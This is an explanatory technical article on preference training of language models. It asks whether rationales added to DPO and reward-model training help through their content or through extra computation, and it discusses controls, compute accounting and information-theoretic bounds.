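# Whether gains from preference rationales come from their content or from extra computation

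## How explanations enter training on human preferences

A preference rationale is a short text that explains why one response to a prompt is better than another. Developers train large language models (programs that write text one token, or word fragment, at a time) on comparisons between responses. Since about 2024, several groups have added rationales to that training, and they mostly report better models, or equally good ones from fewer comparisons. It is less clear why this works. A rationale carries information about the comparison, but it also gives the model more text to process. If a stronger model wrote the rationale, training on it can also pass on some of that model's skill.

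### Preference pairs and the DPO loss

A preference pair consists of a prompt and two responses, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. Paid annotators supply many of the marks, and chat applications also collect them from ordinary users, as the online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes. Often a stronger language model marks the responses instead of a human. The mark doesn't include the reason for the choice, and the preference can be slight. In 86.6% of the human-labelled pairs used for training in *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques* (Ye, Greenlee-Scott and colleagues, 2024), annotators called the chosen response only "slightly better".

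*Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales* (Just, Jin and colleagues, 2024) used a small open model, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, to write rationales for an existing dataset of preference pairs. One of those pairs will serve as the example from here on. Its prompt asks which organs secrete hormones that help maintain homeostasis, the body's stable internal state. According to the 46-word rationale, the chosen response is better because it directly names the kidneys, while the rejected one "goes into excessive detail". The rationale would fit, for example, a chosen response of "The kidneys" and a rejected response that also names the kidneys but spends a full paragraph on blood filtration, salt balance and urine.

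(The same model also wrote a longer, 88-word rationale for this pair, and that one praises the chosen response for its *detailed* account of the hormones and faults the rejected response for leaving them out. The two rationales can hardly both be right. It is only one pair, but a fluent reason for a known verdict is evidently easy to produce, whether or not it is the true one.)

To turn marks into a training signal, most methods assume the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It supposes that each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden quality score, the reward $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of a person preferring $y_w$ to $y_l$ depends only on the difference between their rewards:

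$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $y_w$ is the chosen response ("w" for winner), $y_l$ is the rejected one, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, and a reward one point higher for $y_w$ gives about 0.73. A scalar reward model is a network that takes a response and outputs one number for its quality. Developers train it by minimising $-\log \sigma$ of the difference between the two responses' scores, which pushes the chosen response's score above the rejected one's. In the classic method, they then use reinforcement learning to make a language model produce responses with high scores, with a penalty for differing too much from the starting model.

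Direct preference optimization, or DPO, skips the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from a known result: the language model that best trades reward against that penalty has a closed form. Turning the formula round expresses the reward through the model itself:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

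In this expression $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the optimal model gives to response $y$ after prompt $x$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same quantity for a frozen reference model (usually the model as it stood before preference training), and $\beta$ is a positive number that sets the strength of the penalty. $Z(x)$ is a normalising constant, and in practice nobody can afford to compute it. But it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. Write $\pi_\theta$ for the model under training, and $d_w$ and $d_l$ for the log-ratios of the chosen and the rejected response, that is, how far training has moved each one's log-probability from the reference model's. Putting the difference in rewards into the Bradley–Terry formula then gives the DPO loss for one pair:

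$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(d_w - d_l)\big), \qquad d_i = \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid x) \quad (i = w, l)$$

As a made-up example for the kidney pair, let $\beta$ be 0.1, and let the reference model give the short chosen answer a log-probability of −12 and the long rejected one −40. At the start the two models are identical, so both log-ratios are 0 and the loss is $-\log \sigma(0) = 0.693$. Suppose that after some updates the trained model gives −10 and −43. The log-ratios are now +2 and −3, the quantity inside $\sigma$ is 0.1 × (2 + 3) = 0.5, and the loss has fallen to 0.474. If the model had moved equally far in the wrong direction, the loss would have risen to 0.974. The initial gap between −12 and −40 doesn't affect the loss, which depends only on how the trained model's log-probabilities differ from the reference model's.

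The gradient of this loss determines how training adjusts the model's weights. The adjustment raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, more strongly for pairs that the model currently ranks wrongly. The gradient does not distinguish the words that made the rejected response worse from the words that were fine.

### Three places to put the reason

An explanation can enter training as text that the language model learns to predict, as a critique that a scalar reward model takes as input, or as a critique that a generative reward model writes. A critique assesses one or two responses and is written or read before a score or verdict is given, whereas a rationale starts from a preference that is already known. The table shows the kidney pair in each of these uses.

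| Route | What the trained model takes in | What the training rewards | What is still written at test time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting a rationale | The question, both answers, and the fact that "The kidneys" won | A higher probability for the 46-word rationale, on top of the DPO loss | Only an answer to the user's question |
| Reading a critique | The question and one answer, followed by another model's critique of that answer | A higher score for "The kidneys" than for the long paragraph | A critique of each answer, by the other model, before every score |
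| Writing a critique | The question and both answers, with no indication of the winner | The right verdict, and in some methods a good critique as well | A critique and then a verdict, by the reward model itself |

Just and colleagues train the model to predict rationales. Their method, rationale-DPO (RDPO), keeps the DPO loss and adds a second term for the rationale. After training, the model gives no explanation unless a user asks for one. Any gain is therefore in its weights, and longer reasoning at test time cannot explain a higher win rate. This makes prediction a better way to separate the effect of content from that of computation, although the extra computation during training remains a possible cause.

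Ye and colleagues use critiques as input to a reward model. They prompt a language model with the question and a single response, without the label, and ask for a critique. They then append the critique to the response and train a scalar reward model on the combined text. The comparative rationale is thus split into two separate critiques, such as "answers directly" for one response and "adds material nobody asked for" for the other. They don't train the critic, but it must run again at test time because the reward model has learned to score responses with critiques attached. In some runs, the critic was GPT-4 Turbo and the reward model was built from a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, so a much stronger model critiqued every test response. An improvement in that setting could come from the reasons in the critique, from the stronger model's verdict implied by those reasons, or from the additional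 text.

Generative reward models write the critique themselves. *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard form, in which the input is a question with responses A and B, and the output is a critique followed by one of the two letters. Training is usually outcome-only, meaning it rewards the right letter regardless of the critique's content. Training can also use human reasons by adding a reward for critiques that make the same points. Other designs judge one response at a time. In *Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024), the model writes out a check of a solution to a mathematics problem, then answers "Yes" or "No" to whether the solution is correct. The score is the probability of "Yes", averaged by default over 32 separately written checks.

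Ankner, Paul and colleagues (2024), in *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models*, built a hybrid model that writes a critique of one response and then outputs a numerical score. They first trained it to imitate critiques by a larger model, Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct. Before training it to score, they replaced those critiques with the model's own, so that it would learn from the kind of critique it would have at test time. Each judgement requires extra computation to generate a critique, or 32 critiques when 32 votes are used. A plain scalar reward model makes only one pass over the text.

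### What counts as an improvement

For models that answer users, the usual measure is the win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers one model's response to another's. The judge is nearly always a language model, because people are slow and expensive. Just and colleagues showed GPT-4o two responses to each of 512 test prompts, in shuffled order, asked which was "more helpful, harmless, and concise", and averaged the results over three rounds. They reported error bars within 3%, so a lead of a point or two means little. Win rates also depend on the opponent, so 60% against a model with no preference training is a weaker result than 60% against a DPO model.

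The judge is instructed to favour concision, and the complaint in the kidney rationale is excessive detail. A model that learned only "be brief" from its rationales could therefore do well on this test. Strictly speaking, that gain would come from content, but it would be much narrower than learning the reasons for people's preferences.

Win rates can also measure a reward model's quality indirectly. Ankner and colleagues sampled up to 16 responses to each of the 500 prompts in the ArenaHard benchmark, used the reward model to select the one it scored highest, and had a judge compare that response with a fixed opponent's answer. The judge was Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, which had also labelled the training pairs and written the critiques. A reward model trained on those critiques has had more exposure to the judge's reasoning than one trained on the labels alone, which could partly explain a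 higher win rate.

The more direct test of a reward model is its accuracy on a benchmark of response pairs where the better response is known. Accuracy is how often the model scores the chosen response above the rejected one, or names the chosen response's letter, and random guessing gives 50%. RewardBench, the standard benchmark in 2024, has 2,985 pairs covering chat, harder chat with trick questions, safety, and reasoning. By October of that year a leading model scored above 90% in all four categories, which leaves little room to show an improvement, and recent work uses newer benchmarks such as RewardBench 2, RM-Bench and JudgeBench.

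Accuracy doesn't measure whether a model chose a response for the right reasons. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, give the example of a request for advertisements of at most 100 characters for a product called Tips. OpenAI's models o3 and o3-mini both picked the same response as human experts, so both were scored as accurate on this item. The experts had listed four reasons, including that the losing response broke the length limit and never named the product. o3 found three of these reasons, while o3-mini found none and gave credit for emoji and for a heading that promised ads under 100 characters.

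Sample efficiency is how few preference pairs a method needs to reach a given performance. It matters because human labels cost money, and Ye and colleagues note that Meta used a million pairs for Llama 2's reward model. The most striking claims for rationales are about sample efficiency. Just and colleagues report that RDPO needed 3,000 pairs to reach the win rate that DPO reached with 9,000. Ye and colleagues report that training on 5,000 pairs with good critiques performed about as well as training on 90,000 pairs without critiques. But these comparisons count pairs, and a pair with an explanation contains more text than a pair without one.

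RDPO processes almost twice as many tokens per pair as DPO if, for example, a prompt has 100 tokens, each response 200, and the rationale 60. DPO runs the model over the prompt with each response, for a total of 600 tokens. RDPO does this too, and also predicts the rationale from the prompt and both responses, which adds 560 tokens. On these figures, RDPO's threefold saving in pairs means it processes about two-thirds as many tokens as DPO, not counting the work of writing the rationales. Just and colleagues acknowledge that rationales can increase computation time.

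Suppose both models are trained on the same pairs, and the judge prefers the one that had the rationales. That model processed nearly twice as much text. It processed the two responses together, which never happens in DPO, and its weights were also updated on 60 more tokens per pair. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether it would have won as often if those 60 tokens had been about something else.

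## What counts as content, what counts as computation, and which control separates them

A control can replace a 60-token rationale with a row of blanks, a recipe, the rationale for a different question, or the same 60 tokens in random order. Each replacement removes some of what the rationale provided and keeps the rest, so the results can differ a great deal. To know what such a test measures, we have to divide both "content" and "computation" into smaller parts.

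### What a rationale can teach

The most specific content in the kidney rationale is that the rejected answer explains far more than the question asks. This reason applies only to this pair, and a model can predict it reliably only by comparing both answers with the question.

The rationale also contains a general criterion that short, direct answers are better. This criterion would fit thousands of other pairs, and a model could learn it without learning why "The kidneys" won. Just and colleagues observe that their shorter rationales share features such as clarity, conciseness and directness across the dataset. If the gain comes from these shared criteria, one sentence of instructions might work as well as 12,000 separate explanations.

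Relevant vocabulary can help too. The longer, 88-word rationale for the same pair names erythropoietin and renin, two hormones that the kidneys make. Training a model to predict those words after a question about homeostasis may strengthen a useful association even if the rationale's argument is wrong, as it may well be here.

Finally, both kidney rationales restate the preference label before giving any reason. In RDPO this adds no information, because the input already identifies the winner. It matters more for a reward model that reads critiques, because the model can score an answer from a verdict such as "this is a bad answer" without using the reasons.

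Wang and colleagues divide judges' written reasons in a similar way. Evidence-grounded reasons cite something concrete, such as the exact place of an error. Criterion-grounded reasons sound professional but don't locate the problem ("the code has a logical error"). Generic or style reasons are statements like "Response B is more detailed". Only evidence-grounded reasons are clearly about the pair being compared.

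### What the extra text can do by itself

Adding a rationale could help a model even if the model learned nothing about preferences from it. The model processes more tokens, and each weight update includes a gradient from those tokens, which may benefit a model that hasn't had enough training.

The added loss is also a language-modelling loss, which rewards the model for predicting the next word of fluent prose. DPO's loss has no such term and depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios. Log-ratios of −5 and −10 therefore give the same 0.474 as the +2 and −3 in the earlier example, even though −5 and −10 mean that both responses have become less likely. Training on ordinary sentences might keep the model closer to normal language, whatever the sentences are about.

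At test time, a model that writes before it answers runs another pass through its network for each token, and later tokens can build on earlier ones. A second model may also contribute its own skill, either as a teacher that wrote the training texts or as a critic that still runs after training. Not every way of using rationales allows all of these effects.

| Source of a gain | Predicting a rationale | Reading a critique | Writing a critique |
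|---|---|---|---|
| More training tokens | Yes | Yes, through longer inputs | Yes |
| Added language-modelling loss | Yes | No, if training only adjusts the score | Yes, if the model imitates supplied critiques |
| More tokens before the answer at test time | No | Yes, from the critic | Yes, from the judge itself |
| Stronger teacher or added capacity | Only if a stronger model wrote the rationales | Yes, if the critic is stronger or adds parameters | Only if a stronger model wrote the training critiques |

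The "No" under prediction holds because RDPO models answer users without writing an explanation first.

The benefit of a stronger teacher is hard to classify as content or computation. The teacher's skill reaches the student as text, so it resembles content, but the teacher might have helped just as much by relabeling the preference pairs without giving reasons. In a fair comparison, the baseline therefore gets the same teacher's labels without the explanations.

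### What each control keeps and removes

The controls in the next table are for rationales that the model learns to predict, but most of them also apply to the other routes.

| Control | What it keeps | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| No rationale, same pairs | Prompts, responses and labels | All content and all added computation |
| No rationale, equal compute | The labels and the total number of operations | All content, and the added language-modelling loss |
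| Filler tokens | The rationale's length and position | All content, and soon nearly all of the language-modelling signal |
| Neutral text of equal length | Length, position and a loss on fluent prose | The reason, the criterion, the relevant vocabulary and the restated label |
| Scrambled rationale | Every word, including any that name the winner | Word order, and with it most of the argument |
| Swapped rationale | Fluent prose and the criteria common to the dataset | The match between reason and pair |
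| Reversed rationale | Fluency, length and most of the vocabulary | The true reason, with a false one in its place |
| One constant general rationale | A single criterion | Reasons and vocabulary specific to the pair, and soon most of the language-modelling signal |

Filler tokens and a constant rationale match the length of a real rationale, but a model memorises a fixed sequence within a few updates. If it gives each of 120 tokens a probability of 0.4, the total loss on them is about 110. At a probability of 0.99, the total is 1.2, and hardly any gradient remains. Neutral text, such as sentences from an encyclopedia, avoids this as long as it differs from pair to pair.

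An equal-compute baseline can be unfairly weak, because more training isn't always better. On one of their two datasets, Just and colleagues saw DPO's win rate fall as they added training data. If the extra compute makes the baseline overfit, it is too easy to beat, so a fair comparison uses the baseline's best checkpoint within the budget.

Several controls used together can split a gain by source. In an invented example, the win rate against a fixed opponent is 60% with no rationale, 62% with neutral text, 65% with swapped rationales and 68% with the real ones. The first 2 points would come from extra tokens and the language-modelling loss, the next 3 from shared criteria and typical vocabulary, and the last 3 from the match between each rationale and its preference pair. Detecting differences this small requires a large test set. With 512 prompts, the standard error of one win rate is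 about 2 points. Reducing the standard error of the *difference* between two independent win rates to 1 point takes roughly 5,000 prompts.

When judges write their own critiques, researchers have no supplied text to swap at test time, but they can change what training rewards. Wang and colleagues changed only the reward, from verdict correctness alone to verdict correctness multiplied by a score for matching human reasons. The judges trained with either reward write critiques, so a gain can't come just from writing one, although the critiques' lengths still need checking.

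### Matched explanations, first in prompts and then in training

Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues used an early version of this design in *Can language models learn from explanations in context?* (2022). Without training any models, they gave a model prompts containing a few solved examples and tested whether adding an explanation after each answer helped it solve the next example. They covered 40 difficult tasks and wrote controls to match the explanations. One control scrambled the words of each explanation, and another replaced it with a true and relevant statement that explained nothing. A third shuffled the explanations within a prompt, changing only which example each one followed.

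The real explanations beat all of these controls, but only in large models. Length, vocabulary and the mere presence of explanatory sentences therefore couldn't account for the benefit. The explanations came after the answers, so the models also didn't have to write one before answering. The experiment can't address training, because it involved no weight updates and so had no auxiliary loss or added gradient to control for.

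An explanation's position can matter as much as its content. *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning* (2022) compared prompts with and without explanations on three datasets. On the first dataset, text-davinci-002, one of the models tested, scored 72.0% without explanations, 81.1% when it explained after answering and 86.9% when it explained first. On the other two, explaining afterwards changed the score by half a point or less, while explaining first added 4.7 and 6.5 points. This pattern suggests that much of the gain there came from test-time reasoning, though the spreads reported for these scores reach 7.6 points.

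*When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues, 2026) is the closest recent successor. It tested four models on six benchmarks, with six examples per prompt, and swapped explanations both within and between datasets. The effect of swapping varied by task. In sarcasm detection, average accuracy was 58.7% without explanations and 81.6% with matching ones written by OpenAI's o3-mini. Swapping them within the dataset lowered accuracy by 6.1 points, to about 75.5%, so the swapped explanations preserved nearly three-quarters of the gain. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, average accuracy was 72.4% without explanations and 76.2% with matching human-written ones. Swapping those within the dataset reduced it by 10.6 points, to about 65.6%, well below the accuracy without explanations.

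(The comparison with "no explanations" is rough. Those prompts used randomly chosen examples, whereas the 81.6% and 76.2% come from examples picked by a measure of how faithful the model's own explanations were. The models also had to write an explanation along with each answer, so some of the surviving gain on sarcasm may be test-time computation.)

Other groups have used this design in training. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*, replaced rationales with blank sequences of equal length. In tasks where real rationales had lowered accuracy, training with the blanks matched training on labels alone. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained small models from scratch to find paths through mazes, some of them with a record of a search algorithm's steps before each solution. A model trained only on solutions solved 10.0% of test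 mazes. One trained with correct records solved 79.9%, and one trained with records swapped between mazes solved 83.3%.

Mazes are very different from human preferences, but the maze result shows how much a swapped text can retain. The swapped records still had the right format and some general information about mazes, and the models still wrote a long sequence before each solution. The experiment removed only the connection to the particular maze, which the models did not need on these mazes.

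### When the control does harm

In the earlier example, the invented win rates were 60% with no rationales and 68% with real ones. If swapped rationales give 50%, real rationales beat them by 18 points, but only 8 of those points are an improvement over using no rationales. The other 10 are damage from training on text that doesn't fit. Someone who compares only real and swapped rationales would wrongly credit all 18 points to content.

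Comparing real rationales with scrambled ones can overstate how much rationales help. *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation* (Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace, 2024) trained the small model GPT-2 on multiple-choice questions about common sense. The model scored 63.1% with labels alone, 67.2% with a rationale before each label, and 34.6% with the words of each rationale scrambled. The gap between real and scrambled rationales is 32.6 points, about eight times the 4.1 points that rationales added over labels alone.

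A model trained on scrambled text before the label learns to write scrambled text, and then has to choose its answer with that text in context. Swapped rationales may teach a model that explanations have nothing to do with the question. Reversed rationales are worse in principle, because they describe the rejected response as the better one. In RDPO, the two parts of the loss would then push the model in opposite directions.

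Mixing good and bad text can also do more harm than using bad text throughout. When Valmeekam and colleagues swapped a small share of the records in a training set of 50,000 mazes, accuracy fell. As the share grew, accuracy recovered and eventually matched or exceeded that of the model trained on correct records. They conclude that consistency matters more than correctness.

Reporting the no-rationale score alongside every control fixes this problem. If a control scores below it, at least part of the gap between that control and the real rationales exists because the control lowers performance. The total gain isn't an upper limit on the value of content either, because the extra text may itself lower the score, and good reasons would have to make up for that loss. A run with neutral text would show whether this happens. If that run scored 57% in the invented example, content would add 11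 points and the extra text would subtract 3.

### Why the order of removal matters

Even with harmless controls, the share of a gain attributed to content can depend on the order of the experiments. Suppose a judge is trained with or without human explanations, and either answers at once or writes a critique first. The accuracies below are invented.

| | Answers at once | Writes a critique first |
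|---|---|---|
| No explanations in training | 70% | 75% |
| Explanations in training | 74% | 85% |

The full system gains 15 points over the plain one. If a researcher adds explanations first and critique-writing second, the explanations add 4 points and the critique-writing adds 11. In the opposite order, the critique-writing adds 5 and the explanations add 10. Both splits add up to 15, but the share credited to content rises from about a quarter in the first to two-thirds in the second.

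Many papers take the finished system and remove one part at a time. Here, removing explanations lowers the score by 10 points and removing critique-writing lowers it by 11. These drops total 21 points, more than the full system's gain of 15. Adding each part separately to the plain judge produces gains that total only 9 points. The remaining 6 points appear only when both parts are present, perhaps because writing a critique gives a judge the space it needs to apply the reasons it has learned.

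*RewardAnything* (2025) takes the first approach. Its judge follows written principles and reasons before scoring. One test removed the principles and another removed the reasoning, and accuracy dropped significantly in both. Each part therefore matters while the other is in place, but the two drops can't be added together or read as shares of the gain.

The same problem arises in financial forecasting. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) notes that the order in which analysts replace inputs can materially change how much credit each input gets. A standard solution is the Shapley value, which averages a part's contribution over all possible orders. In the invented example, explanations get (4 + 10)/2 = 7 points and critique-writing gets (5 + 11)/2 = 8, for a total of 15. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) points out that methods which only remove or only add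 single parts neglect interactions, while Shapley values always add up to the whole gain. However, splitting the 6 joint points evenly is a convention, and nothing about the judge makes that split the correct one.

Publishing results for all the combinations is more informative. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this for a reward model that guides a navigating agent. It trains four versions, with and without a loss on people's reasons, and with and without a penalty that regularises the reward. The number of combinations doubles with each added part, so testing every combination of the four kinds of content and four kinds of computation described above would take 256 training runs.

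A further limit of RDPO is that developers can't add a reason without also adding tokens, though they can add tokens alone. They therefore can't test content without extra computation, and have to measure the effect of computation first. Any benefit that needs both is then counted as an effect of content.

### Counting the operations

An equal-compute baseline requires an estimate of how much compute each method uses. The usual unit is the floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication. For a model with $N$ parameters, a forward pass takes about $2N$ operations per token, and the backward pass that computes the gradient takes about $4N$. Training therefore takes roughly $6N$ operations per token, and a pass through a frozen reference model of the same size takes $2N$, as in the accounting of *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026). Prompt tokens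 count in full even when the loss covers only the completion, because the model still has to process them, as *When Does Reasoning Help Entity Disambiguation?* (2026) notes.

Take a prompt of 200 tokens, two responses of 250 tokens each and a rationale of 120. These lengths are illustrative and don't come from any dataset. DPO turns the pair into two sequences of 450 tokens, 900 in total, and runs both the trained model and the reference model over them:

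$$C_{\text{DPO}} = 6N \times 900 + 2N \times 900 = 7{,}200N$$

RDPO's added sequence has 200 + 250 + 250 + 120 = 820 tokens and needs no reference pass:

$$C_{\text{RDPO}} = 7{,}200N + 6N \times 820 = 12{,}120N$$

Training on a pair therefore takes about 1.7 times as much compute with a rationale. But RDPO used 36.4 million $N$ for 3,000 pairs, while DPO needed 9,000 pairs and 64.8 million $N$ to reach the same win rate. If a model of the same size generates the rationales, reading the 700 tokens of prompt and responses and writing 120 more, that adds $2N \times 820 = 1{,}640N$ per pair. This raises RDPO's total to 41.3 million $N$, or 64% of DPO's.

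That conclusion depends on the size of the model that writes the rationales. At these lengths, the compute saving disappears once that model has more than about 5.8 times as many parameters as the model being trained, or roughly 40 billion for a 7-billion-parameter model. With a 405-billion-parameter model, such as the one Ankner and colleagues used to write critiques, the 3,000 pairs would take about five times as much compute as DPO on 9,000.

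Other details change the figures less. DPO processes the shared prompt twice unless the software is written to avoid it, as *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) explains. Processing the prompt once would reduce the compute per pair to $5{,}600N$ without a rationale and $10{,}520N$ with one. For methods with no reference model, such as the one in *ORPO* (2024), a rationale nearly doubles the compute, from $5{,}400N$ to $10{,}320N$. The $6N$ rule also leaves out the part of attention whose compute per token grows with the length of the text. By the formula in *Compute-Constrained Data Selection* (2024), that part adds only about 1.5% for an 820-token sequence in a 7-billion-parameter model with 32 layers and an attention width of 4,096.

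Training on 3,000 RDPO pairs takes about as many operations as training on 5,050 DPO pairs, or 5,730 counting the operations used to write the rationales. A DPO run of that size is the equal-compute baseline. If DPO really needs 9,000 pairs to catch up, the number of operations can't explain RDPO's advantage. The kind of operations still could, because additional DPO steps still don't put both responses in one sequence or train on fluent prose about them. Replacing each rationale with 120 tokens of varied neutral text would match both RDPO's sequence structure and its $12{,}120N$ training operations per pair.

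## How much information a rationale can add to a preference label

Matching the number of operations doesn't show how much a rationale's content could help. Just and colleagues use information theory to calculate how much a rationale reveals about a preference, then derive bounds suggesting that a revealing rationale lets a model learn from fewer pairs. The calculation is sound, but it measures information the learner mostly has already, and the bounds rest on conditions that RDPO is unlikely to meet.

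### Bits about a verdict

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. For a variable that is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, it is

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, an event with probability 0.7 has 0.88 bits, and a certain event has none. Let $S$ be a prompt with its two responses, $Z$ the preference (1 if the annotator prefers the first response), and $R$ the rationale. The conditional entropy $H(Z \mid S)$ is the average uncertainty about the preference for someone who has read the pair. Conditional mutual information is the amount by which the rationale reduces it:

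$$I(Z;R \mid S) = H(Z \mid S) - H(Z \mid S,R)$$

To calculate this, Just and colleagues reduce each rationale to a single vote, for the first response or for the second. Take a pair for which $P(Z=1 \mid S)$ is 0.7, with a rationale that agrees with the label 80% of the time. The rationale favours the first response with probability 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62. After such a rationale, the chance that the annotator preferred the first response rises from 0.7 to 0.56/0.62 = 0.903. After a rationale for the second response, it falls to 0.14/0.38 = 0.368. The remaining uncertainty is

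$$0.62 \times H(0.903) + 0.38 \times H(0.368) = 0.645 \text{ bits}$$

The rationale has therefore contributed 0.881 − 0.645, or about 0.24 bits. The table gives the same calculation for other cases.

| How often the rationale agrees with the label | $P(Z=1 \mid S) = 0.5$ | $P(Z=1 \mid S) = 0.7$ | $P(Z=1 \mid S) = 0.95$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (uninformative) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 80% (moderately informative) | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
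| 90% (moderately informative) | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.12 |
| 100% (maximally informative) | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.29 |

A rationale can add the most information when the pair alone leaves the preference uncertain. Just and colleagues also conclude that rationales help most when a predictor that sees only the pair is overconfident. They write the true probability as the predictor's estimate plus an error term, but their formula uses only the sum, so a true probability of 0.7 gives 0.24 bits whether the predictor correctly estimated 0.7 or overconfidently estimated 0.9.

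In their data, the model that wrote the rationales saw the label first. Rationales that always support the label belong in the bottom row, however poor their reasoning. The two rationales for the kidney pair contradict each other, but both count as maximally informative because they endorse the chosen response, and so would the sentence "The first response is better."

The single vote also leaves out nearly all of the information in the rationale. Suppose a 60-token rationale takes 60 bits to encode for someone who already has the pair. If the pair leaves 0.88 bits of uncertainty about the preference, at most 0.88 of those 60 bits are about the preference itself. The other 59 or so encode the reason for it, along with much arbitrary wording.

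### From bits to fewer pairs

The link to sample efficiency comes from a theorem about generalization error, which is how much worse a model does on new data than on its training data. Xu and Raginsky (2017), in *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms*, proved that this error is small on average if the trained model retains little information about its training set:

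$$|\text{average generalization error}| \le \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2}{n}\, I(\theta; D)}$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $D$ for the whole training set, $n$ for the number of examples and $\sigma$ for how widely the loss varies (at most 1/2 for a loss between 0 and 1). Just and colleagues split $I(\theta;D)$ into the information that comes from the labels, the pairs and the rationales. For a model trained without rationales ("un") and one trained with them ("ra"), they obtain

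$$\text{gen}_{\text{un}} \le \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2}{n}\big(I(\theta_{\text{un}};Z) + I(\theta_{\text{un}};S \mid Z)\big)}$$

$$\text{gen}_{\text{ra}} \le \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2}{n}\big(I(\theta_{\text{ra}};Z) + \eta_1 + \delta\big)}$$

The bound with rationales holds under three conditions, which define $\eta_1$ and $\delta$. The rationale must contain little information beyond the label, so that $H(R \mid Z) \le \eta_1$. It must also reveal the label, so that $H(Z \mid R)$ is small. Given the labels and rationales, the model must learn little more from the prompts and responses, so that $I(\theta_{\text{ra}};S \mid Z,R) \le \delta$.

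Just and colleagues expect the terms $I(\theta;Z)$ to be about equal in the two bounds. Rationales then lower the bound if $\eta_1 + \delta$ is smaller than $I(\theta_{\text{un}};S \mid Z)$. If rationales shrink the expression in brackets to a third, the same bound holds with a third of the pairs. This would match the threefold reduction in pairs reported for RDPO.

But these are upper bounds, and a lower bound doesn't guarantee a lower error. If the bounds were 0.10 with rationales and 0.20 without, the true errors could still be 0.09 with rationales and 0.03 without. A small generalization error doesn't guarantee a good model either, since a model that ignored its training data would have none. As Xu and Raginsky point out, the loss on new data is the training loss plus the generalization error, and in general no algorithm can minimise both at once.

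(Just and colleagues also state their bounds as holding with high probability, whereas the theorem they apply is about an average. Xu and Raginsky's high-probability result has a different form, in which the number of examples needed grows as the permitted chance of failure shrinks.)

The condition on $\delta$ assumes much of what the argument is meant to establish. The bound for training without rationales includes everything the model learns from the prompts and responses, while the condition requires that a model trained with rationales learn hardly anything more from them. Just and colleagues call their justification partial and say that a full one would depend on the training algorithm. The condition looks doubtful for RDPO, because RDPO's DPO term directly changes the probabilities of the words in both responses.

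The condition on $\eta_1$ favours the wrong rationales. A rationale that only restates the label satisfies it perfectly, because anyone who knows the label can predict the text. A specific reason, such as one that mentions kidneys, can't be predicted from the label alone, so it makes $\eta_1$ larger and the bound worse.

The bound also has a problem of scale, because the theorem concerns information about the whole training set, and $n$ independent rationales carry $n$ times as much as one. If $\eta_1$ limits the information in each pair, the total is $n\eta_1$, the $n$ cancels, and that part of the bound never shrinks as the data grows. With 59 bits per rationale, the bound is at least 4.5 for a loss that can't exceed 1. If $\eta_1$ instead limits the information in the whole training set, thousands of rationales together must contain almost nothing beyond their labels. A real model won't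 memorise every rationale, so its error can be far smaller than the bound. Showing this would require estimating how much the model retains, but Just and colleagues use the full content of the rationales instead.

They cite the harm from irrelevant rationales as support for the theory, arguing that irrelevant text has a large $\eta_1$. But swapping rationales between pairs hardly changes $\eta_1$. The collection of texts stays the same, and a text can carry at most 1 bit of information about a choice between two responses, so swapping can raise $H(R \mid Z)$ by at most 1 bit per pair. Any harm from swapped rationales must therefore have another cause.

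The theorem also concerns a different model from the one RDPO trains. Just and colleagues analyse a model that predicts the preference from the pair and the rationale, while RDPO trains a model to predict the rationale from the preference. The model in the theorem is closer to a reward model that takes critiques as input, and it has the same risk of copying a verdict stated in the text.

In *RORA*, Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) measured how much a rationale's score depends on giving away the answer. They trained a small model to answer true-or-false questions with various rationales attached, and scored each kind of rationale by how much it raised the log-probability of the right answer. For the question of whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse, the human-supplied rationale consisted of facts such as "People can ride horses." Rationales of this kind scored 0.121 on average, while a sentence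 that only stated the answer scored 0.673. After the researchers trained the model to ignore words that give away the label, the facts scored 0.115 and the bare answer scored 0.038.

### What remains once the learner has the label

The label is already part of RDPO's input, so a useful rationale must add something else. *REV* (Chen, Brahman and colleagues, 2022) tried to measure what a rationale adds beyond the question and the answer. It compared the rationale with a "vacuous" one that just combines the two in a sentence, such as "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator." But Jiang and colleagues note that a vacuous rationale may already determine the answer, which leaves almost no uncertainty for a real one to reduce. In their test, the bare answer got a higher REV score (0.147) than the human-supplied facts (−0.038).

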